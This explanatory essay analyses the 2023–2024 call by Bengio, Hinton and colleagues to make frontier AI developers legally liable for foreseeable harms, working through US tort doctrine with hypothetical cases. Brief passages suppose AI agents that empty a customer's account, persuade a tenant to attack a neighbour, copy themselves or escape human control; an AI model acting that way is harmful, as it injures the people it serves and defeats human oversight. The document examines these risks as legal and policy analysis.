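# The 2023–2024 call by leading scientists to make frontier AI developers liable for foreseeable harms

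## The call and the liability law behind it

On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 24 academics and policy experts called on governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), proposed several measures, including making frontier developers legally liable for certain harms that their models cause. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024.

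The liability proposal is a single sentence in the October 2023 paper. Its meaning depends on tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation from those responsible.

### The authors and the occasion

Three of the authors held the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari was also an author, as was Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who died before the paper appeared in *Science*. Four authors worked at Chinese institutions. Most were computer scientists, and only a few, such as Gillian Hadfield of Toronto and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law, specialised in law or governance. The computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell joined for the *Science* version,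 bringing the number of authors to 25.

TIME reported that this was the third prominent statement by AI experts that year. In March, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. In May, more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stuart Russell, a co-author from the University of California, Berkeley, told TIME that by October governments had accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do about them.

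The October 2023 paper recommended that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also recommended that governments require developers to register their models and report incidents, and that regulators be able to examine advanced systems before release. For exceptionally capable future models, governments should be prepared to license or halt development. Little of this was new. TIME noted that the recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts, so the paper's weight came largely from its signatories.

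Few binding rules existed at the time. China's chatbot regulations had taken effect in August, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from 15 developers. Some companies were already resisting stricter rules, complaining of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks, according to Mukherjee (2023) in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, a Reuters report on the paper's release.

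The *Science* paper appeared the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. Its authors judged that governments had done too little in the six months since the first, at Bletchley Park. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, Russell stressed that the paper called for strict government regulation rather than voluntary codes written by industry.

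The authors presented their independence from industry as a reason to listen to them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the May statement on extinction, but none of them is an author of the October paper. Russell told TIME that the paper's thinking was "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". The qualifier "reasonably" matters because several authors had ties to companies, which are disclosed in the acknowledgments of the *Science* paper. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Pieter Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was an investment partner at AIX Ventures. Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Of these firms, only OpenAI was a frontier developer, so the liability proposal would have affected the others little, if at all.

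### What a tort suit is

A tort is, roughly, any civil wrong that is not a breach of contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has written on AI liability, gave this definition in Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Torts include car accidents, medical malpractice and a punch in the face. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company allegedly responsible (the defendant), usually for money. In criminal law, by contrast, the state prosecutes and may imprison the offender.

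*Spano v. Perini Corp.* (Fuld, 1969), an opinion for New York's highest court, shows the parts of such a case. On 27 November 1962, two companies jointly digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. Spano said the blasting had wrecked the building, and Robert Davis said it had damaged a car he had there for repairs. Both sued the two companies.

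The companies were the natural defendants even though some employee must have fired the charges. An employer is generally liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work. When several defendants caused the same injury, most American states let the plaintiff collect the full damages from any one of them, and that defendant can then recover a share from the others. Other states limit each defendant's liability to its own share. Weil applied the same rules to a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. A person injured by the model could potentially sue all three.

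In a jury trial, the judge decides questions of law, such as what duty a blaster owes to the neighbours, and the jury decides questions of fact, such as whether this blaster breached that duty. The jury normally sets the damages too, though Spano's trial had no jury.

In the United States most of this is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. Congress and the state legislatures can change the rules by statute. Congress can also displace state tort law in a particular field, which lawyers call preemption.

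### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, a plaintiff must ordinarily prove four elements.

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a certain standard of conduct. A company that blasts next to a garage owes its owner reasonable care. Some defendants owe more than that. A doctor must meet the standard that prevails in the medical profession.
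- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard. The blaster may have used far more dynamite than the job needed, or skipped a routine check of the charges.
- Causation: the breach led to the injury. This has two halves. The damage would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for the law to recognise. Typically a defendant pays only for injuries that it could reasonably have anticipated.
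- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise. A cracked wall or a broken leg qualifies. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as the takings of a shop whose customers stayed away during the blasting.

A plaintiff who fails to prove even one element loses the claim. In the Brooklyn case, the factual dispute was over causation. A contractor who leased part of Spano's premises testified that the building had been undamaged before that day. He said he heard an explosion at about noon while working three blocks away, and returned a few hours later to find a cracked wall, a broken window and a ruined floor. The companies' expert blamed the damage on poor maintenance and the building's age.

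Spano and Davis alleged negligence in their complaints, but at trial they did not try to prove breach, meaning that the companies had blasted carelessly. Under the New York law of the time, this should have defeated their claims. Since 1893 the state's courts had required proof of negligence in blasting cases unless the explosion physically threw something, such as rock, onto the plaintiff's land. A careful blaster therefore did not have to pay for a wall cracked only by the shock.

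### Strict liability and product liability

Spano and Davis relied on strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The trial judge accepted the argument, but two appellate courts rejected it because the 1893 rule bound them. In 1969 the state's highest court abandoned the rule, as most American states had already done. Fuld reasoned that blasting carries a substantial risk however carefully people do it. The old rule was based on a worry that strict liability would stifle construction. But Spano was not trying to stop anyone from blasting, and Fuld framed the question as "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", the party that blasted or the innocent neighbour.

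Strict liability removes the need to prove breach, but a plaintiff must still prove the other elements. Spano had to show that the explosion caused the damage, and the high court sent the case back for a ruling on that question. In *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969), the New York Appellate Division then found causation proven and restored the original awards.

Strict liability is the exception in American law. According to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, negligence became the general basis of tort liability at common law, while strict liability survived in limited areas, such as injuries by wild animals kept as pets. Strict liability also applies to activities that lawyers call abnormally dangerous, such as blasting.

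Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. Suppose a fuse burns too fast because of a manufacturing fault, and the dynamite goes off while a worker is still beside it. The worker can sue the company that sold the fuse without proving that it was careless. The worker only has to show that the company was in the business of selling such goods, that the fuse was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have justified this rule partly by reasoning that a business can bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the injured person can.

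Unlike Spano's claim, this one requires a defect. A blaster can be liable even when the dynamite works as intended, but the seller of a sound fuse is not strictly liable merely because someone got hurt. American law's shift to strict product liability from the 1960s on made it much easier for injured people to recover damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). From the 1980s, many states passed laws that limited what injured people could claim.

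### Compensatory and punitive damages

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the loss. The trial court awarded Spano about $4,400 for the garage and Davis $329 for the car. If the explosion had injured a passer-by, compensation could also have covered medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering, which has no market price. Weil told Filan that juries listen to experts and then come up with a number, and described most damages calculations as "pretty black box".

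Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant or deter others. They do so only for especially bad conduct, and Weil gave the threshold under current law as malice or recklessness. A company that had blasted with ordinary carelessness would not meet it. A company might meet it if its engineer had warned that the charge would bring down the garage and it fired the charge anyway to save a day's work. Davis could then have collected considerably more than $329 for the same damaged car. The Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and statutes may cap either kind.

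### Why economists want liability

Liability compensates people for losses that have already happened. Economists care more about how it affects people who have not yet caused harm but know they would have to pay for any they cause.

They start from the externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that produces it. The City of New York contracted with the tunnel companies for the digging. Spano was not a party to the contract, and it did not require either side to count the risk to the garage as a cost of the tunnel. Weil described AI to Filan in the same way. A developer sells a product, a customer buys and uses it, and the price does not include the risk to third parties.

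Suppose a blast has a one-in-two chance of doing $4,400 of damage to a neighbour's garage, and the contractor could cut that chance to one in ten by using smaller charges, at an extra cost of $1,000. The expected damage, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, would fall from $2,200 to $440, so spending $1,000 would prevent $1,760 of expected damage. A contractor who owned the garage would pay for the smaller charges. If someone else owns it and the contractor owes nothing for the damage, the big charges are cheaper for the contractor, and the neighbour bears the risk. If the contractor has to pay for the damage, the smaller charges become the cheaper option.

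Weil wants AI companies to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world and stood to lose all its value. In theory, liability has this effect, but he doubted that the existing tort system achieves it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal think tank's comments on a state report about frontier models, adds that liability gives a company an incentive to take care that grows with the harm it expects to cause, and leaves the company to work out the precautions itself.

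In the October 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the externality argument by comparing AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. AI companies may similarly be tempted to collect the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences. The comparison supports government action in general, of which liability is only one form, and Weil uses pollution as an example of a harm that lawsuits may handle badly. When exhaust fumes do a little damage to a great many people, it makes little sense for each person to sue every driver, and a fuel tax may work better. Tort law works best when the harm is concentrated, as it was in the case of the wrecked garage in Brooklyn.

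## What the scientists' statements say about liability

Requests for AI liability had appeared since the spring of 2023, mostly as one item in a longer list. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors narrowed the request to harms that developers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They revised the sentence for their May 2024 paper in *Science*, adding references to existing law and to unpredictable systems. In that paper they also proposed that developers be liable if their safety claims turn out to be false.

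### Earlier requests in 2023

The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter, who included Bengio and Russell according to TIME, also wanted developers and policymakers to build a system for governing AI that included "liability for AI-caused harm." The phrase covers every kind of AI system and harm, and the signatories did not say who would pay or whether a victim would have to prove carelessness.

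In April, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organised the letter, followed it with a policy brief called *Policymaking In The Pause*. Liability is the fourth of the brief's seven recommendations and takes up about a page. The other six are outside audits of certain AI systems, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, measures against leaks of models, funding for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Most of these need public money or a new agency, while liability relies mainly on existing courts. A victim still has to identify the company responsible and prove a case against it.

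*Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list from the Center for AI Safety dated June 2023, puts liability first. The center, which had organised the May statement on extinction, wanted policies that could be supported both by researchers worried about present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and by those worried about future catastrophes. It chose three existing proposals: legal liability, closer regulation of how companies develop their models, and human oversight of automated decisions.

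The case for liability in the list comes largely from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. In a brief on the European Union's AI Act, AI Now had objected to rules that would let the developer of a general-purpose model avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which it called "a dangerous loophole". For example, a small firm might pay for access to such a model and build a tool that screens job applicants, under a contract in which the developer accepts no responsibility for the model's behaviour. If the tool then marked down women, the small firm would be responsible, even though it never saw the training data and might be unable to fix the fault. The Center for AI Safety added that better liability rules could help people harmed by misinformation or biased algorithms, and would push companies to prioritise safety from the start.

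AI Now was concerned with who in the supply chain pays. The one-page list does not address how careful a company must be to avoid paying. A law could void the developer's disclaimer and still hold the developer liable only for carelessness.

In their October paper, Bengio and colleagues cite the list to support the claim that investing in governance and safety will help with both present and future harms, but they do not cite it on liability. They cite the AI Now brief a little closer to the proposal, as one of four works at the start of the paragraph on liability, in support of combining several governance mechanisms. The sentence on liability has no citation, so the references do not show where the proposal came from, though either document may have influenced it.

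### The October 2023 sentence

Bengio and colleagues wrote that regulators should hold "frontier AI developers and owners legally accountable for harms from their models" where those harms "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". The word "liability" does not appear in their paper.

This wording is narrower than the phrase in the March letter. The authors wanted the closest scrutiny for a small number of the most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and they wanted to spare academic research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy. The sentence would therefore not cover the firm with the applicant-screening tool unless it also owned the underlying frontier model. The authors did not define "owners". The word presumably includes a company that buys a model from its developer, but it does not obviously include a customer who only pays to use one.

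The range of harms is less clear. The paragraph containing the liability sentence is limited at the start to AI systems with hazardous capabilities, and the paragraph before it gives examples: copying themselves without human help, breaking into computer systems, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. The authors evidently had large dangers in mind, but the liability sentence, read alone, covers any harm from a frontier model, including a false accusation against a private person.

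The condition about foresight and prevention resembles negligence, under which a careful defendant is not liable. It fits awkwardly with the rest of the October paper, in which the 24 experts warned that frontier systems develop unforeseen capabilities that people discover only during training or well after release, and that researchers can test large models only by trial and error. They also wrote that if advanced autonomous systems existed already, nobody would know how to make them safe. The condition does not settle who should win if, for example, a model turns out months after release to be good at breaking into hospital networks, a criminal uses it for that, and the hospital sues. The developer could cite the experts' warning that such abilities emerge without warning, while the hospital could reply that the same experts had named hacking as a capability to test for before release.

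"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" treats liability as insufficient to control the most capable future AI systems. It first proposes registration and incident reporting, so that governments can see what companies are building. For systems with hazardous capabilities, it then proposes legal accountability and safety standards that depend on what a model can do, as measures that could prevent harm and create incentives to invest in safety. It calls for "further measures" for the most capable future systems, such as models that could escape human control. These include licences, pauses, limits on access, and security that could withstand hackers working for a state.

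A sentence this general was probably easier for 24 people from several countries and disciplines to sign than a detailed legal scheme would have been. One of them, Abbeel, had not signed the earlier open letters, and told TIME that this paper's cautious optimism fitted his view better. Another co-author, commenting on a forum copy of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, described it as the first joint expert statement on what governments and technology companies should do, aside from pausing AI. It was not the first on liability, because the March signatories had already asked for that alongside the pause. The October paper added the restriction to frontier developers and to foreseeable, preventable harms.

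### The press wording and the policy supplement

Many readers saw the proposal worded differently. The Reuters story by Mukherjee, which Insurance Journal (2023) also carried, attributed to the paper a sentence that is not in it. That sentence said governments should "mandate that companies are legally liable for harms from their frontier AI systems", with the same condition about foresight and prevention. VentureBeat and the progressive news site Common Dreams kept the original phrase, "legally accountable".

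A government that mandates liability would normally pass a law allowing injured people to sue for damages. Holding a company accountable could mean that too, but it could also mean that an agency fines the company or orders it to withdraw a model, and the victim receives nothing. The October paper assigns this task to regulators, who ordinarily do not decide private claims for damages. The Reuters version therefore sounds much more like a call for new tort law than the published sentence does.

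The source of the quotation is unclear. It could be an earlier draft, a summary for journalists or the policy supplement that accompanied the paper. A variant copy of the paper by Bengio and colleagues has a different abstract but the same liability sentence, so that version does not explain the discrepancy.

The supplement was a separate document, released on the same day according to Common Dreams. The fullest press account is *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. The signatories called for oversight and monitoring of frontier models, which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities and pose severe risks to public safety. Their recommendations included whistleblower protection, a registry and a licensing system, and powers for regulators to audit AI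 development and pause it if necessary.

BetaKit does not mention liability, but it presented these items as examples, so the omission is weak evidence about the supplement as a whole. The supplement's definition of a frontier model still matters for liability. It covers models that could be dangerous, whereas the October paper also describes the frontier by the cost of the supercomputers used for training. If training became cheaper, a dangerous model from a small company could fit the supplement's definition but not the paper's description.

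The paper by Bengio and colleagues has a supplement, and the short introduction that directs readers to it lists rapid job displacement, automated misinformation, and large-scale cyber and biological threats as risks of coming systems. Tort law would suit some of these better than others. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack can prove its loss and put a monetary value on it. A translator who loses income because clients switch to a chatbot ordinarily has no claim against the chatbot's developer, just as a typist had no claim against the makers of word processors.

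### What the *Science* paper added

The *Science* paper keeps the October condition almost word for word and adds to it. It also uses the word "liability", which removes most of the doubt about whether accountability included lawsuits. The first part of the revised sentence calls on regulators to clarify the legal responsibilities that arise from existing liability frameworks. The October version did not mention existing law, so a reader could have concluded that no existing law applied to AI developers.

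A developer that carelessly injures someone can already face a negligence claim. But according to an essay in Noema magazine, developers are currently liable only if they omitted well-established precautions, and the plaintiff must prove that those precautions would have prevented the harm. That requirement is difficult to meet because AI safety methods are new, and few precautions have had time to become well established.

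Clarifying liability law was also a theme in Washington soon after the October paper, when the Senate held a closed-door forum on AI, privacy and liability in November 2023. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told the senators that existing law would function well by default in some respects, but that AI would present unusual challenges in others (Arnold, 2023, in *AI Insight Forum*). On that view, legislators need to find the places where existing rules give no clear answer, rather than write a new liability code. The applicant-screening tool is one such case, because a court has to know whether the developer or the small firm was supposed to test the model for bias before it can decide which of them was careless.

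It is less clear that regulators are the right people to do this. An American agency could publish safety standards, and a court might consider them when deciding what reasonable care requires. But changing who owes a duty to whom would usually require a court decision or a statute. The *Science* paper was written for governments in general and does not say how the task would be divided in any one country.

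The next addition addresses the objection about unpredictable models. Bengio and colleagues write in *Science* that developers should be accountable for harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems "whose behavior they cannot predict". Suppose a developer releases an agent that can make payments for its users, even though in testing it sometimes did things that none of the engineers could explain. After release, the agent empties a customer's account in a way nobody had imagined. Under the October wording, the developer could argue that it could not have foreseen that particular transfer. Under the revised wording, the question is what the developer could foresee when it released the agent. It knew that the agent was powerful and erratic and would have access to money, so it could foresee that some customer would lose money.

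This makes ignorance a much weaker defence. Otherwise, a company could benefit from testing a model less, because it could then be said to have foreseen less. The addition addresses only half of the October condition, though, since harm must still be preventable. With an unpredictable system, the one reliable precaution may be to keep it off the market. Taken seriously, the addition means that deploying such a system could be careless even if the developer ran every test then available. A court might hesitate to go that far. The addition also covers only deployment. If a model did damage during training or after being stolen, a victim would have to rely on the general part of the sentence.

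In a separate passage, the authors proposed another liability rule, this one for safety cases, the structured arguments developers would have to use to convince a regulator that a model's risks are acceptable. They wrote that governments should hold developers liable if their safety claims are later falsified. "Falsified" here means "shown to be false", not that anyone forged data. The authors wanted safety cases to consist of claims that evidence could disprove.

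A developer might tell the government that its model cannot help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and a year later outside testers might get it to do so. If nobody has been hurt, tort law normally provides no remedy, because there is no loss to compensate. The authors may have meant that a government could fine the developer, or that the false claim would count against the company if someone were injured later, but they did not say which. They also did not say whether an honest mistake would be enough for liability. If it were, a developer that had tested its model diligently and reported the results truthfully could still be liable. The rule would then go beyond negligence and come close to treating the developer's claim as a guarantee.

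The *Science* paper claims less for liability than the October 2023 version did. The October version said that safety standards and legal accountability could prevent harm and encourage investment in safety. The *Science* paper attributes these effects to liability combined with safety cases and with evaluations that have consequences. A written safety case could help someone injured by a model to sue, because it would record what the developer knew about the model and what it had promised, which are the things the victim would most need to prove.

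### The scientists' dialogues in 2024

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, also worked on statements with a more international purpose through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first meeting produced the Ditchley statement in October 2023. Two more meetings followed, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September.

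The main recommendations from the 2024 meetings in Beijing and Venice do not include liability. Participants in Beijing agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the three recommendations from Venice, which concern emergency preparedness, a framework for assuring that systems are safe, and independent research into safety and verification. The Venice participants worried that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity".

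The subject of these meetings explains much of the difference. The dialogues were about what governments should agree with one another, while courts apply liability rules country by country. Still, the scientists evidently did not think every statement on AI risk had to include liability. They included it alongside other measures when they advised governments on domestic regulation, but left it out when they turned to international agreements.

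### What both papers leave out

Neither the October paper nor the *Science* paper proposes strict liability or mentions punitive damages. Without punitive damages, a developer whose model nearly caused a disaster would owe only for the damage the model actually did. The papers also don't mention insurance, although a company that can't pay a judgment has less reason to fear one. They set no threshold of harm, so the same sentence on liability would apply to a scratched car and to a pandemic.

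The Future of Life Institute (2023) was more specific. In November 2023, weeks after the October paper, it published a position on two liability laws then under discussion in the European Union. It wanted strict liability for providers of general-purpose AI. For high-risk systems with a narrower purpose, it wanted to keep a fault standard but reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would have to show it had been careful. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the *Science* paper, also places the burden of proof on developers, but only when they present a safety case to a regulator. It does not propose the same rule for court cases, where it would help victims who cannot see what happened inside the company.

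A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) shows how many choices a legislator would have to make. It makes a developer strictly liable when a model causes catastrophic harm, and treats frontier development as an ultra-hazardous activity only in those cases. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, the victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost according to how far each had caused the harm. The scientists addressed none of these choices in their sentence. They also left out AI Now's complaint about disclaimers, which was the main argument for liability in the one-page list they cited.

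These omissions need not mean that the authors had considered and rejected the stricter rules. The October paper has less than four pages of text before its references, and liability was one of more than a dozen measures. The sentence also does not limit liability to harms that developers could have foreseen and prevented, so a government could follow it and add strict liability for catastrophes. Existing law already imposes liability without fault in some cases, notably for defective products, and the *Science* authors wanted regulators to clarify existing law without suggesting that they weaken it. But the fault standard is the only one the authors endorsed, and they gave no reasons for preferring it or for going no further.

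Their references do not supply the missing reasons. The October paper cites 59 works, none of them tort scholarship. The closest to legal research are an article on whistleblowing in technology companies and a proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for private regulators that would compete under government supervision. The *Science* paper cites 95 works, and much of the new material on governance concerns safety cases. Bengio and colleagues cite European guidance on air navigation, American guidance on infusion pumps and a British defence manual, but again no tort scholarship, even though they had expanded what they wrote about liability.

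Legal scholars such as Weil developed the theory of AI liability largely independently of the scientists' call, drawing on older work about dynamite, nuclear power and defective products. The policy supplement may have drawn on that work too, but press accounts of the supplement do not describe its sources. In the two papers, the scientists named a goal and a standard of fault but did not make the legal argument for either.

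## Harm that can be foreseen and prevented: the fault standard

The scientists' condition resembles negligence. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. So on this point the scientists were asking for something close to what American victims already had, though how much it helps victims depends on how a lawsuit would go.

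In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses a developer's frontier model to write a computer worm that ruins equipment in hospitals across the country, at a total cost of $10 billion. Before releasing the model, the developer had considered and rejected a $50 million safeguard against such misuse. One of the hospitals, which has never been the developer's customer, sues.

### Duty to a stranger

The hospital has no contract with the developer and does not need one, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

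*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) arose when a railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty of care because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to everyone and that foreseeability matters only later, when a jury decides whether an injury is too remote from the careless act.

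Abungu (2026) writes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, while Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others leave foreseeability to the jury. The difference matters to an AI company because the judge decides whether there is a duty and can end the case at that stage. Abungu wants courts to accept the general risk that autonomous AI agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and to stop asking at the duty stage whether the developer should have foreseen danger to a particular plaintiff.

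A hospital full of networked machines is an obvious potential victim of a worm, and its ruined scanners are property damage, so the duty requirement would probably not defeat this claim, though it could easily defeat others. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the consumer has no remedy under existing negligence law, because the duty to avoid purely financial loss applies only in narrow circumstances. The same gap affects a child who suffers severe distress, but no physical injury, after a chatbot engages in sexualised conversation.

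### Breach and the Hand formula

The hospital must next prove that skipping the safeguard was careless. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard with the danger of leaving the barge empty. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, a defendant is negligent when it omits a precaution for which

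B < P × L

Many precautions lower a risk without removing it. In those cases P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose the developer's safeguard would have cut the chance of the $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would have fallen from $200 million to $100 million. The safeguard cost only $50 million, so skipping it was negligent. It would have been worth buying as long as it cut the probability by more than half a percentage point.

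If the developer had installed the first safeguard, a 1% chance of the worm would remain. A second safeguard that removed this risk for $150 million would cost more than the $100 million in expected harm it prevented, so a careful developer could decline it. If the worm then appeared, the hospitals would bear the $10 billion loss. Negligence is narrower here than the scientists' sentence, which does not mention the cost of prevention. The scientists may have meant "reasonably" to limit liability in this way, but they did not say so.

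Juries do not normally do this arithmetic. California's standard instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. For a frontier model, no one could give the jury reliable figures of 2% and 1% anyway. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues note that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

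Courts therefore look at what other companies do. Failure to follow an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Following them is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary guidance on AI, such as the Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry legal weight. That framework is very general, so a jury would probably learn more from what rival developers did before releasing similar models.

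### Factual cause

To prove causation, the hospital first has to trace the worm to this developer's model, which may be hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

The hospital then has to show that the safeguard would have made a difference. In our invented figures, the disaster happens in 2 cases out of 100 without the safeguard and in 1 out of 100 with it, so half of the disasters would have happened anyway. A plaintiff normally has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning more than 50%, so exactly 50% is not enough. On the statistics alone, even a plainly negligent developer would owe nothing. The hospital would need evidence about this particular attack, such as a record showing that the safeguard would have blocked the criminal's requests.

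Weil thinks this is a serious obstacle to suing AI developers. A plaintiff may prove that a developer tested its model too little and still be unable to prove that more testing would have changed the outcome. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a lung disease. It was very hard to show that the correct dose would have spared her. Judge Guido Calabresi held that when an act is wrongful because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it.

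On this reasoning, the hospital could win, because the developer was careless in leaving the model open to misuse by hackers, and a hacker misused it. But Ramakrishnan describes Calabresi's version of the rule as perhaps especially favourable to plaintiffs, and the rule allows a court or jury to infer causation without requiring it to, so a developer could not count on either outcome before release.

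### Foreseeable kinds of harm and criminal misuse

The last requirement is proximate cause, the rule that an injury must not be too remote from the careless act. Courts ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that the defendant should have guarded against. If the developer left out a safeguard against malicious code, damage by malicious code is the right kind of harm, even if the developer did not foresee which flaw in the hospital's software the worm would exploit. If the criminal had used the model to forge a will instead, the lack of that safeguard would not support a claim.

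Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to dwell on the particular chain of events. "Computer crime" was foreseeable even if "a worm that entered through an outdated infusion pump on a holiday weekend" was not. The breach stage is easier for plaintiffs, because juries consider the whole range of dangers that the conduct created. Two equally drunk drivers are equally negligent even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. At the proximate-cause stage, juries look harder at the actual injury, and a claim can fail because the type of harm, the sequence of events or the victim was too unexpected.

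The developer would also argue that the criminal, not the developer, attacked the hospital. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, under the modern trend, a third party's misuse protects the defendant only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies would struggle to show that, since many have publicly acknowledged the danger of serious misuse.

Court rulings on other dangerous things vary widely. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory that keeps anthrax must take care to stop others from stealing it and using it to kill. But car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences. Some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they considered such liability bad for society.

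A frontier model can resemble any of these, depending on what it does. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Holding the developer liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well seems as implausible as holding the car dealer liable. A model that can carry out an attack on a hospital network by itself is much more like the anthrax.

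Different states may therefore decide the same case differently, as they have with guns. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey also expect this in their primer for developers and policymakers, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). In the Senate forum of November 2023, Arnold warned that if courts treat the criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation, victims can sue only the criminal, who rarely has much money. Arnold asked Congress to require developers to test for capabilities open to misuse and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

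### Models that nobody can predict

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, proposed holding developers liable for foreseeable harm from systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. A developer that knew its model was erratic could then not use surprise as a defence.

Some lawyers doubt that courts would apply this reasoning to AI. Abungu describes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee's argument that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, one can hardly expect a "reasonable person" to. Arnold likewise warned that courts may treat harm from an unexpected capability as unforeseeable and so not hold the developer liable.

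Abungu answers that developers cause the unpredictability themselves. They choose huge neural networks over simpler models, such as decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow. They also give an agent a goal and let it work out how to reach it, because this works better than writing rules for every situation. Abungu argues that a company should not escape liability because of a property it accepted for the sake of performance. The argument is weak in treating simpler models as an alternative. No decision tree can do what a frontier model does, so the developer's real choice is whether to build a frontier model at all.

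Even so, a modest version of the clause is sound. Knowing that a model is unpredictable makes some kinds of harm foreseeable. A developer that gives an erratic agent control over a building's heating can foresee burns and fires, but that doesn't mean it could foresee the agent persuading a tenant to attack a neighbour. The foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing if a developer only had to foresee that something bad might happen.

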